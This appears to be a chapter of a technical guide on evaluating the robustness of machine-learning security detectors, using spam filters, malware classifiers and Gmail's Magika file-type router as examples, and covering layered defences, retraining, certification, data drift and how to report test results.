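A bound on a classifier alone can greatly overstate the danger to a system that has other defenses. Suppose a white-box test shows that at most 400 of 1,000 spam messages could evade the classifier, and a separate check on the senders' accounts blocks 600 of the 1,000. If the two results are unrelated, the account check would miss about 40% of those 400, so at most about 160 messages would get through. The bound on the classifier alone is two and a half times that number.

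That multiplication is risky because the two results may well be related. Spammers who build up trustworthy accounts may also be the ones who tailor their messages. Of the 400 messages that can evade the classifier, the number that get through could be anywhere from 0, if they all come from blocked accounts, to 400, if they all come from accounts that pass the check. If a message has to pass both checks, the extra layer cannot raise the number above 400, so the classifier's bound still holds for the whole system. To claim a lower figure, the operator has to attack both layers together.

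Layers also protect against some attackers more than others. A limit on queries slows an attacker who needs the classifier's answers, but not one with a stolen copy, who can prepare the message offline. Systems that look for suspicious patterns of queries may not stop even an outsider. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) argues this about several such systems, including Blacklight, which had looked very effective in earlier tests.

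Some attacks do get past every layer. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that employees of five companies had reported over ten months. All the messages had passed the companies' security systems, and only the recipients had recognised them. Because the study covered only messages that got through, it cannot show what share the layers stopped. It also could not include messages that fooled the recipients.

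### Retraining

Many operators retrain their detectors regularly because normal activity and attackers' methods change. The retrained version may catch an input that an attacker prepared for the previous one. elShehaby and Matrawy ran what they believe are the first experiments on how continuous retraining affects gradient-based attacks on intrusion detectors. They periodically retrained the detectors on recent data, without adding altered examples, and report that this can make the attacks less effective.

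Suppose retraining changes the five-feature detector's weights for C, D and E from −1.5, −0.9 and −0.3 to −0.6, −0.9 and −1.4. An attacker with last month's weights still adds C and D, and the new detector scores that file at 0.7 and catches it. An attacker with the new weights adds D and E instead, which lowers the score to −0.1, and the file evades detection.

Retraining makes weights stolen from the old detector less useful, but an attacker who knows the new detector can evade it just as easily. Li and colleagues' white-box attacker succeeded every time despite monthly retraining.

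The protection from retraining therefore depends on how quickly an attacker can catch up. If the detector's operator returns scores, the attacker in the example can rank the three additions again with four queries. An attacker who has to collect thousands of new files and train another surrogate may fall weeks behind.

An operator can measure the protection that retraining provides by keeping old versions of the detector. The tester attacks last month's version with full knowledge of it, submits the same altered inputs to the current version, and then repeats the white-box attack on the current version. If the old inputs get past the current detector 15% of the time and the new ones 40%, retraining lowers the evasion rate by 25 percentage points against an attacker who is a month behind. The operator loses this protection if the attacker obtains the current version.

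## When the bound understates the danger

A worst-case bound can be correct and still understate the damage an attacker can do. The attacker might attack a different part of the system, make changes the test left out, or try again with another file. The bound can also understate the damage because the test files are out of date.

### The file-type classifier in Gmail

Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages. A fast check looks for signatures of known malware. Other software then identifies each file's type and sends it to a scanner specialised for that type, because running every scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive. Magika, a small neural network, is one of the programs that identify file types. It reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Google says that using Magika let it scan 11% more files with its specialised scanners for malicious documents.

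When Google published Magika in February 2024, its announcement, *Magika* (2024), stated that the company used it to route files in Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes how a team mostly from Google suspected that Gmail used the published model unchanged, sent sample files through Gmail and saw the same behaviour. The two versions shared the same weights, so anyone who had downloaded Magika had white-box access to part of Gmail's defences.

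The researchers had permission from the Gmail team and sent malware only to their own accounts. Google has since fixed the flaw, and the attacks no longer work on Gmail.

The first test covered Magika on its own, using 1,130 files, ten of each type it could recognise. An attacker with full knowledge of the weights could make Magika misidentify 90% of the files by changing 10 bytes, and over half by changing fewer than three. The paper also gives five bytes for the 90% result. This test ignored whether the altered files would still open. In a second test, on seven common formats including PDF and Word documents, the attacker could change only bytes that do not affect how a file works. Changing 13 bytes then succeeded on 90% of the files, and changing more succeeded on all of them.

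These figures measure how often Magika was wrong, not how often malware reached an inbox. Gmail had other checks, including rules based on file extensions, that could block a file or send it to the right scanner anyway. The researchers got one malicious PDF through the whole pipeline. Getting past the other checks made the file look less familiar, so some recipients might not have opened it. The experiment shows that the attack was possible, but not what share of malware could have got through.

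A white-box test of the PDF scanner would have missed this weakness, however strong the simulated attack. Suppose at most 50 of 1,000 malicious PDFs can evade that scanner, but an attacker can make the router misidentify 900 of them. If the other scanners detect none of the misrouted files, between 900 and 950 get through. Unlike an extra check that every file must pass, a router can increase the number of files that evade the system, because it determines which checks they face.

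### Which parts of a classifier can stay secret

The simplest remedy was to give Gmail a different model from the published one. The researchers tested several ways of making the two models differ, against an attacker who knows the design and training method and can train surrogate models on similar files. The table shows some of the results, but its rows are only roughly comparable because the attacks changed different numbers of bytes.

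| What the operator keeps secret | Surrogates the attacker trains | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 90% with 10 bytes |
| The weights, from a new training run | one | 35% with 10 bytes |
| The weights, from a new training run | many | close to the rate with full knowledge |
| Which parts of the file the model reads | up to 4,096 | above 90% |
| A key that scrambles the bytes | 512 | 20% with 50 bytes |

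New weights gave little lasting protection, because a change that fools many surrogates at once probably exploits something the target has learned too. Training many surrogates also takes fairly little compute here, because the model is only a few megabytes, according to Google. Changing the network's architecture helped somewhat, but the attacker could vary the surrogates' architectures too.

The operator could also hide which parts of a file the model reads by shifting each part up to a few hundred bytes in either direction. The possible shifts are few enough that an attacker can cover many of them with surrogates. The attacker can also narrow them down by sending test files and observing the answers, so this secret fails the requirement that queries not reveal it.

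The researchers also tried adversarial training, which trains the private model on altered files. It helped against changes up to the size used in training, but attacks that made larger changes succeeded almost every time. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed 10 bytes, and to below 90% when they changed 15. Google reports that Magika processes hundreds of billions of files a week, and losing two percentage points of accuracy would add two billion mistakes for every hundred billion files.

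The defence that Google deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, which adds less than a microsecond per file. It uses one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common encryption method that normally uses at least ten. More rounds made the model much less accurate, probably because they hid the patterns it needs to recognise file types. The model learns from scrambled bytes, so surrogates trained with other keys learn different rules. Even with 512 surrogates and 50 changed bytes, the attacker fooled the model only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not have depended on the surrogates, since changing that many bytes at random can also cause mistakes.

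A key is a better secret than the weights because there are far too many possible keys to cover with surrogates. The operator can also replace it after a leak, but must then retrain the model on newly scrambled files. An attacker might still be able to work out the key from the model's answers. A single round of AES is much too weak to protect a message, and the experiment tested surrogates with other keys but did not try to recover the real one.

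The 20% therefore applies to attackers who rely on surrogates and do not have the key. The researchers report that an attacker who searches by querying the target directly can do better, and say that a white-box attacker could still succeed. An operator who wants a figure that holds even if the key leaks has to repeat the white-box test with an attacker who knows the key.

Google still publishes the model, and released a new public version in November 2025, a month after the paper on the attack (*Announcing Magika 1.0*, 2025). Downloading the public version should help an attacker much less as long as Gmail's version has its own key. The researchers argue that publication also helps defenders, because outsiders can study a realistic system. This case is only weak evidence for that, since Google's own staff helped find the flaw and could have examined a private model.

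### Components outside the test

Flaws can also lie in the ordinary program code that connects several models. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and they report in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) that the vulnerabilities they found often came from the way this code combined the models' outputs. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed these vulnerabilities. In one common problem, a model failed to reject an invalid input and passed it on to the next model, which was not designed to process such data. Evtimov and colleagues do not name the systems or count the flaws, so their account does not show how common such problems are elsewhere.

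The five-feature detector could fail in a similar way if it relied on a separate program to unpack each file and list its features, and that program returned an empty list for any file it could not read. The detector would then receive none of the five features, score the file −1.0 and pass it. A white-box test that starts from the correct feature list would never find this failure, because features A and B are always present in its version of the malware.

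Some operators add a drift detector, which flags files unlike the training data for people to inspect. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on a malware classifier combined with a drift detector. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the detector did not rank it among the 500 most unusual files. The attacker could build surrogate models from a tenth of the training data. In the Windows experiments, the attacker could increase only 17 of the 2,381 features.

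Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. The drift detector CADE measures how far a file is from typical examples of each class. Against the classifier and CADE together, the success rate eventually fell as the changes grew, because the altered files no longer looked like ordinary harmless ones. Transcendent, another drift detector, measures distance from the boundary between the two classes. Very large changes could still work against it, because they moved the malware far onto the harmless side.

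A bound on the classifier alone still holds when the system also includes a drift detector, but a tester who wants to claim a lower one needs an adaptive attack on both parts. Against the drift detector CADE, attacks built with a surrogate of the detector's model remained more effective as the changes grew than attacks built with a surrogate of the classifier.

Yang and colleagues also simulated a poisoning attack, in which the attacker adds altered harmless files to the data the operator uses for retraining. An evasion test does not measure the damage from such an attack.

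### Larger or different changes

A bound for changes up to a certain size doesn't cover slightly larger ones. The protection can disappear quickly beyond the limit, as it did when the researchers trained Magika on altered files. Li and colleagues found the same for their image-based Windows malware detector. They trained some versions to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel, and others up to 8/255.

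| Largest change in training | Largest change in the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2/255 | 2% to 5% |
| 2/255 | 8/255 | 70% |
| 8/255 | 8/255 | 9% |

The first row covers the two best training methods, averaged over several months. The other two rows cover the best method at a 2% false positive rate. With a weaker method, a detector trained at 2/255 missed every file at 8/255.

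The Magika evaluation counts changed bytes to compare defences. It doesn't claim that real attackers would stop at any particular number, and it points out that changing 100 bytes of a file is not necessarily more noticeable than changing 10.

A model can also withstand one kind of change well and another badly. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 image classifiers trained to withstand attacks. It used six kinds of attack that the models had not been trained against, including larger changes, shifts in colour and slight distortions of shape. Average accuracy was 18 to 42 percentage points lower than against the attack they had been trained against, depending on the group of models. The model that did best against the familiar attack was 70.7% accurate against it but only 35.8% accurate against the unfamiliar ones. Another model was less accurate against the familiar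 attack, at 53.8%, but more accurate against the unfamiliar ones, at 46.2%.

### Certified robustness and security

A certificate removes doubt about whether the simulated attack was strong enough, but it still applies only to certain changes and one model. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may still read it as a guarantee of safety, and warns that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

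Their main objection is that a certificate shows how far an input is from one that would be labeled differently, not whether its current label is correct. An input that an attacker has already altered can therefore be certified too. In the five-feature example, the malicious file with C and D added scores −0.2, and the detector passes it. The only feature left to add is E, which lowers the score to −0.5. A certificate could correctly guarantee that no further addition would change the label, even though the file is malware.

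This is a strong objection to using certificates to decide whether to trust a new file. It matters much less in a test before deployment, where the tester knows which files are malicious and counts a certificate only if the model labels the file correctly. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates have their usual meaning when the true label is known, but point out that a deployed model doesn't have that label.

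Another objection concerns how certificates measure distance. Many limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes each of d features by t, the distance by this measure is

$$\sqrt{t^2 + t^2 + \dots + t^2} = t\sqrt{d}$$

A certificate with Euclidean radius r covers an attacker who changes each of d features by t only if t is at most r/√d. With a radius of 0.5 and 2,500 features, t can be at most 0.01. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.02 is outside the certified region, even though 0.02 is much smaller than 0.5. Rotating or shifting an image can also move it a long way in Euclidean distance while leaving it easy to recognise.

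Cullen and colleagues add that a certificate can help an attacker who can see it, because it shows where not to look for a successful change. They recommend giving access only to trusted users. This is a reason to keep the certificate for each input private, though an overall certified detection rate reveals much less.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates of this kind. It treats resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical settings, and argues that proofs end the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it. The two positions are largely compatible. A proof ends the cycle for the changes it covers, but an attacker can still use others. Cullen and colleagues also accept that a partial guarantee improves security, but fear that it will make operators neglect their other defences. They support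 this prediction mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees that companies have used as advertising.

### Repeated attempts

A detection rate describes the average file, but an attacker who wants to get into a company's network may need only one success. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

An attacker whose attempts each have a 5% chance of success has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, and a 90% chance in 45. If the 20% success rate against Gmail's new defence applied independently to ten different files, the chance that at least one would fool Magika would be 89%.

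What counts as a separate attempt depends on the test. A white-box bound covers every allowed version of a file, so if none of them can evade the detector, submitting hundreds of them will not help. The attacker needs a different malicious program or a change outside the allowed set. If the success rate was measured with surrogates, altering the same file in another way counts as a new attempt, because it may succeed where the first version failed.

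Attempts are rarely independent. A detector that always gives the same answer for a given file will catch it 20 times out of 20 if it catches it once, and it may catch 20 closely related programs for the same reason. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. If a defender knows only that each of 20 attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

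Real malware developers do make repeated attempts. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that they often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and revise the code until no scanner detects it. A company running its own detector may then see only the final version.

Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with thorough knowledge of every component and the models' weights. They suggest that a system should stop accepting inputs and returning answers after several failed attempts. If it stopped after five, the 64% chance in the example would fall to 23%. The limit would not apply to attempts made elsewhere, such as on a public scanner.

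### Changes in the data after testing

Malware changes continually, so a bound measured on old files may not hold for new ones. In the data that Li and colleagues used, between 27% and 50% of the malware families found each month had not appeared the month before.

Detectors can still work well for a few months after training. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, trained a malware detector on a year of files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

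Longer gaps can be much more damaging. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested Android malware detectors on apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. The table shows the range of average results for six kinds of detector that use static features. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flagged apps that are malicious. The ranking score is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious app higher than a random harmless one.

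| Apps in the test | F1 score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| From the same period as the training apps | 89% to 92% | 97% to 98% |
| Newer | 39% to 44% | 68% to 85% |
| Much newer | 28% to 36% | 80% to 85% |

The ranking score fell much less than the F1 score, so the detectors could still tell many malicious apps from harmless ones. Adjusting the threshold might therefore recover some of the lost performance. The F1 score also depends on the share of malicious apps in the test set, and the results varied greatly between test years.

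Nobody attacked the detectors in these tests. If a detector's ordinary detection rate falls from 95% to 50%, a bound of at least 60% detection under attack no longer holds, because an attacker who leaves the malware unchanged evades detection 50% of the time, more than the 40% the bound allows.

The operator can't necessarily correct the old bound by subtracting the same drop from the new detection rate. The image classifiers in *OODRobustBench* show why. Its main comparison lists these accuracies for the most and least robust models, on familiar images and on images that differed in source or quality.

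| Model and images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust, familiar | 93.2% | 70.7% | 22.5 points |
| Most robust, different | 76.0% | 44.4% | 31.6 points |
| Least robust, familiar | 83.3% | 43.3% | 40.0 points |
| Least robust, different | 64.9% | 25.3% | 39.6 points |

For the most robust model, subtracting the old degradation from the new accuracy would give an estimate of 53.5%, about nine points too high. The same calculation would be almost exactly right for the other model, so the operator would have to rerun the attack to know whether the estimate was accurate.

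*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) reports a more optimistic result, that both measured and certified robustness carried over to kinds of images the models had not seen. Its models had trained on several kinds of images, while those in *OODRobustBench* had trained on one, which may explain much of the difference. Even in *OODRobustBench*, models that were more robust on familiar images were usually more robust on the others too. Neither study tested malware, which attackers deliberately change to avoid detection.

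Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed when the files first appeared. They measured precision, the share of flagged files that are really malicious, and averaged it over thresholds that catch more and more of the malware. With harmless files mixed in, their detector scored 0.57 out of 1 on these evasive files and 0.90 on malware from families missing from its training data, even though that malware made up an even smaller share of its mixture. Whatever helped the evasive files get past the antivirus products therefore seems to have made detection harder than belonging to an unfamiliar family did.

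Some of the evasive files may have come from developers who tested them against scanners first. A simulated attack that starts from ordinary malware has to change files the detector easily recognises until it misses them. A real attacker may start with a file the detector already scores close to the threshold, which needs a much smaller change to evade detection.

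## Using the bound to choose and report defences

A worst-case bound shows how many malicious inputs could get past a detector if attackers adapted them, but not how often attackers will adapt their inputs. An operator choosing between two detectors usually needs to consider both.

The choice is easy when one detector is at least as good as the others with and without an attack. Biggio and colleagues compared eight linear spam filters, using two kinds of classifier and four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. All eight did about equally well on unaltered mail, so a defender could not have chosen between them from an ordinary test. When a white-box attacker could add or disguise words, one of the filters with 20,000 words clearly beat the rest at every limit on the number of changes. Even so, changing 30 to 50 words per message was enough to get all the spam past any of the eight, including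 this one.

### Weighting by how often attackers adapt

More often, the detector that holds up better under attack catches less ordinary malware. Let q be the share of malicious inputs that attackers have adapted to evade the detector. The expected detection rate is then

$$D = (1-q)\,D_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,D_{\text{attack}}$$

An ordinary test sets q to 0, and a worst-case test sets it to 1. Biggio and colleagues use the same kind of mixture to describe data under attack, and in their spam test they assume that the attacker altered every spam message.

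Suppose detector A catches 95% of ordinary malware and 60% under the worst-case attack, while detector B catches 92% and 85%. Both have a false positive rate of 1%.

| Share of malware adapted (q) | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| 5% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| 10.7% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| 25% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 85.0% |

B is 3 points worse on ordinary malware and 25 points better under attack, so it is better overall when q is above 3/(3 + 25), or about 11%.

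The break-even point depends on how realistic the worst-case figures are and how much harm each missed file does. If real attackers lack A's weights, and A would catch 80% of their adapted files while B still catches 85%, B is better only when q exceeds 37.5%. With the original worst-case figures, the break-even point falls from 11% to 1.2% if each missed adapted file does ten times as much harm as a missed ordinary one.

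Some authors use p, the share of all inputs that are adapted attacks, instead of q, the share of malicious inputs that are adapted. Raff and colleagues use p in their break-even formula for robust models. If 1% of files are malicious and attackers have adapted 10% of those, q is 10% and p is 0.1%, so an operator who confused the two would be wrong by a factor of 100.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) used p to choose a threshold for a detector that flags altered images by looking for inconsistencies in how the classifier's layers process them. It counted an unaltered image as a success if the classifier labelled it correctly and the detector did not flag it, and an altered image as a success if the detector flagged it or the classifier labelled it correctly.

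| False positive rate | Success on unaltered images | Success on altered images | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.8% | 71.4% | 65.6% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 81.0% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 82.3% |

Yun and colleagues prove that overall accuracy is never below the product, whatever the share of attacks, p. The product is highest at a false positive rate of 10%, so they choose that rate when p is unknown. If p is at most 1%, a tighter version of their bound favours a rate of 1%.

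The product is a looser bound than necessary, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two success rates and so can't fall below the smaller one. When p is unknown, a false positive rate of 5% is the best choice by that minimum, because it guarantees 88.5% accuracy instead of 84.6%.

Either guarantee is only as reliable as the attack used to test it, and these figures come from a single-step gradient attack. When Yun and colleagues used adaptive attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together, the defence's success rate on altered images, at a false positive rate of 5%, fell from 91.5% to between 21% and 34%, depending on the attack.

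### Why past attacks are a poor guide

The formula treats q as a fixed number, but attackers decide whether to adapt, and the choice of detector affects that decision. Suppose an attacker earns $100 from each malicious file that gets through:

| Detector | Chance an ordinary file gets through | Chance an adapted file gets through | Extra income from adapting a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | $35 |
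| B | 8% | 15% | $7 |

If adapting a file costs $10, doing so is profitable against A but not against B. An operator who saw that 2% of last year's malware was adapted would expect A to catch 94.3% and B to catch 91.9%, and would choose A. Once attackers noticed that adapting was profitable, A's detection rate would fall towards 60%, whereas B's would have stayed near 92%.

Real attackers have different costs and need time to learn what works, so q would probably rise gradually, though it could jump if somebody publishes a tool that makes adapting cheaper. Raff and colleagues, who advise most companies against robust models, accept that as a company improves its other security, attacking the model eventually becomes the easiest way in. They therefore recommend that companies include robustness in their long-term plans.

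Past records can also understate q because they leave out successful evasions. If attackers adapt 100 of 1,000 malicious files, detector A catches 855 of the ordinary files and 60 of the adapted ones. Adapted files then make up 10% of the malware but only 6.6% of the malware in the detector's log.

To better estimate the frequency of attacks, Raff and colleagues recommend picking inputs at random and having people check them thoroughly. If 3,000 random inputs include no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of all inputs. That may still not be enough to choose between A and B. If 1% of inputs are malicious, 0.1% of all inputs is 10% of the malicious ones, which is just below the break-even point. The check also relies on people recognising adapted files, and it cannot show what attackers will do next month.

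Choosing by the worst case is reasonable when attackers need little money or effort to adapt compared with what they can gain, when the operator cannot replace the detector quickly, and when the more robust detector detects nearly as much ordinary malware. Choosing B lowers detection by at most 3 points, if no attacker adapts, whereas choosing A could lower it by 25 if they all do.

The same rule can give a bad answer when a more robust detector misses much more ordinary malware. Suppose a third detector, C, catches 70% of ordinary malware and 66% under attack. Its worst case is 6 points better than A's, but it catches 25 points less ordinary malware, so it does better overall only if attackers adapt more than 81% of their files. An operator who can switch detectors within a day might also reasonably use A and keep B ready, if regular random checks would reveal a rise in q.

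### Managing the risk without a robust model

An operator can also try to reduce q directly. Raff and colleagues argue that companies can manage many attacks on machine learning this way, without paying for a robust model. They recommend several measures against evasion:

- requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key before anyone can use the model
- adding rules written by people, as long as an attacker can't easily get around them
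- retraining regularly, so that an attack soon stops working
- checking random predictions, and looking more closely at customers whose behaviour doesn't fit their stated purpose

These measures can change which detector is better. When q is 20%, B catches 90.6% of malware and A catches 88.0%. If stricter access cut q to 5%, A would catch 93.3% and B 91.7%. A would still catch 60% in the worst case, and the operator would depend on the access controls continuing to work.

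Raff and colleagues support their argument with eight cases. In one, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check and collected $77 million on false invoices. Raff and colleagues think the office could have prevented much of this by registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key. This would have been a more direct solution than a more robust face recogniser, since a key does not depend on what someone looks like.

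The argument is weaker in another case, where researchers built a copy of a commercial spam filter and used the copy to evade the original. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the researchers did not attack the other parts of the filtering system, but that leaves open whether those parts would have stopped the messages.

One case that did need a robust model was the antivirus product Cylance, which combined a learned detector with a list of trusted software. Researchers reverse-engineered the product and found that text associated with the trusted software could make malware look harmless. Limiting access was little help because the company sold the product to home users, so anyone could buy a copy. Raff and colleagues also recommend prioritising robustness for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products.

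They rate black-box and grey-box evasion as realistic but white-box evasion as impractical, with a frequency close to zero. These ratings are their own judgement and do not measure how much any recommended measure reduces attacks. They rate white-box evasion low partly because attackers have easier options, such as packing, which compresses or encrypts malware to hide its contents. That is a good reason to test against packing before spending money on defences against gradient attacks, but it does not mean that fewer malicious files will get through.

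### Scoring which attacks are feasible

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer a more systematic way to decide which attacks matter for a particular system. The system's owner chooses one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers questions about what that attacker can see and do. Other questions ask how much harm different failures would cause. For an attack carried out digitally, the score is

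$$S = \min(10 \times F \times R \times I,\; 10)$$

where F is feasibility, R is the success rate in published research on similar systems, and I is the impact. To calculate F, the method multiplies the answers for everything the attack requires, takes the logarithm, and rescales the results so that they run from 0 to 1 across all the attacks on its list. It sets the score to zero if the attacker lacks something essential. For example, a score-based attack gets zero if the system never reveals its scores.

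Shapira and colleagues applied the method to a malware classifier for email. The attacker was an outsider who could send messages and see whether they arrived.

| Attack | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Evasion by trying variations and observing the decisions | 7.5 |
| Evasion with a surrogate trained on similar public data | 6.9 |
| Evasion with a surrogate trained on the real training data | 6.5 |
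| Reconstructing emails from the training data | 6.2 |
| Finding out whether a particular email was in the training data | 4.5 |

A surrogate trained on the real data should imitate the classifier better, but it ranks lower than one trained on public data because an outsider would struggle to get the real data. The ranking suggests the operator should run a label-only test and a transfer test first.

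The scores do not measure how often attacks happen, and the formula leaves out attackers' motives and costs. The scores are also relative, because rescaling always gives the easiest attack on the list a feasibility of 1, even if every attack is hard. An operator therefore can't use a score of 7.5 as an estimate of q or safely compare it with a 7.5 from another system. Zeros need care too, because a white-box attack that scores zero for an outsider could become the greatest danger if the weights leaked.

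Three experts gave the method an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy across six systems. They saw its rankings before judging them, so they may have been more likely to agree than if they had ranked the attacks themselves. They also pointed out that the questionnaire leaves out the number of queries, although an attack that needs many is easier to notice. The published success rates add uncertainty too, because a language model extracted them from papers, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8.

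To update a score after retraining a model on altered examples, Shapira and colleagues multiply the score by the attack's success rate against the retrained model. This exaggerates the benefit of retraining, because the original score already includes a success rate. If retraining cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 30%, the score should halve, but their method would cut it by 70%.

### What a test report should contain

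Someone who buys or approves a detector usually sees only a report of the test. If the report omits certain details, they cannot tell which attackers the result covers.

| Item | What the tester should state | What to ask if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether the attacker has the features, scores, labels, training data or weights, and how many queries | Would the result still hold if the weights leaked? |
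| Goal and allowed changes | What counts as success, what the attacker can add or remove, and whether the tester built working files | What could a real attacker do that the test ruled out? |
| Attacks and checks | Each attack with its settings, and the checks for a weak attack | Did any attack work without gradients, and did it do more damage? |
| Results | Detection without an attack and at several levels of knowledge, all at the same false positive rate, plus any certified figure | Which attacker does the headline figure describe? |
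| System boundary | Which components the test included and which it left out | What handles the input before it reaches the detector? |
| Date and version | The model version, the threshold, the age of the test data and the date of the test | Has the operator retrained the model or moved the threshold since? |

If the tester can't answer these questions, the reader should treat the figure as the result of one experiment and not as a bound.

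Results at several levels of attacker knowledge are more useful than a single worst-case figure because different attackers know different things. Suppose detector B catches 92% of ordinary malware, 90% of malware from attackers with a surrogate model and 85% from attackers with the weights. If these make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the malware, B should catch 91.7% overall. The operator can repeat the calculation with other shares to estimate the detection rate after a leak.

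Biggio and colleagues simulated attacks on a system that identifies people by face and fingerprint together. When set to accept 90% of genuine users, the system accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors. An impostor with a perfect copy of someone's face got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of a fingerprint got in about 70% of the time. Averaging the two rates would have hidden how much the system relied on fingerprints. They state that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic, so a reader knows the figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

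Yun and colleagues list the limits, number of steps, starting points and other settings of each attack they ran. They include a gradient-free attack to check for hidden gradients. They also note that this attack never used the detector's score, so a reader can see that the check covered the classifier but not the detector. They give some settings only as "default", so a reader can't repeat those attacks without knowing which version of the software they used.

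A well-worded claim about detector B might read:

> In October 2026 we tested version 3.2 on 2,000 malicious files from September, at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 92% of the unaltered files, and 85% when we chose the most damaging of our three attacks for each file. The simulated attacker knew the weights and could add up to 20 features but remove none. We proved that no such additions can lower detection on these files below 78%. We did not test the program that unpacks files before classification.

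The same test would not support the claim "The detector stops at least 85% of attacks, even if the attacker knows everything about it." The tester has proved only 78%, so a stronger attack might push detection below 85%. The attacker may also know how to remove features or exploit the unpacking program, neither of which the test covered. A buyer could take "85% of attacks" as a forecast for next year, when the malware will be different and an attacker whose first file fails can try another.
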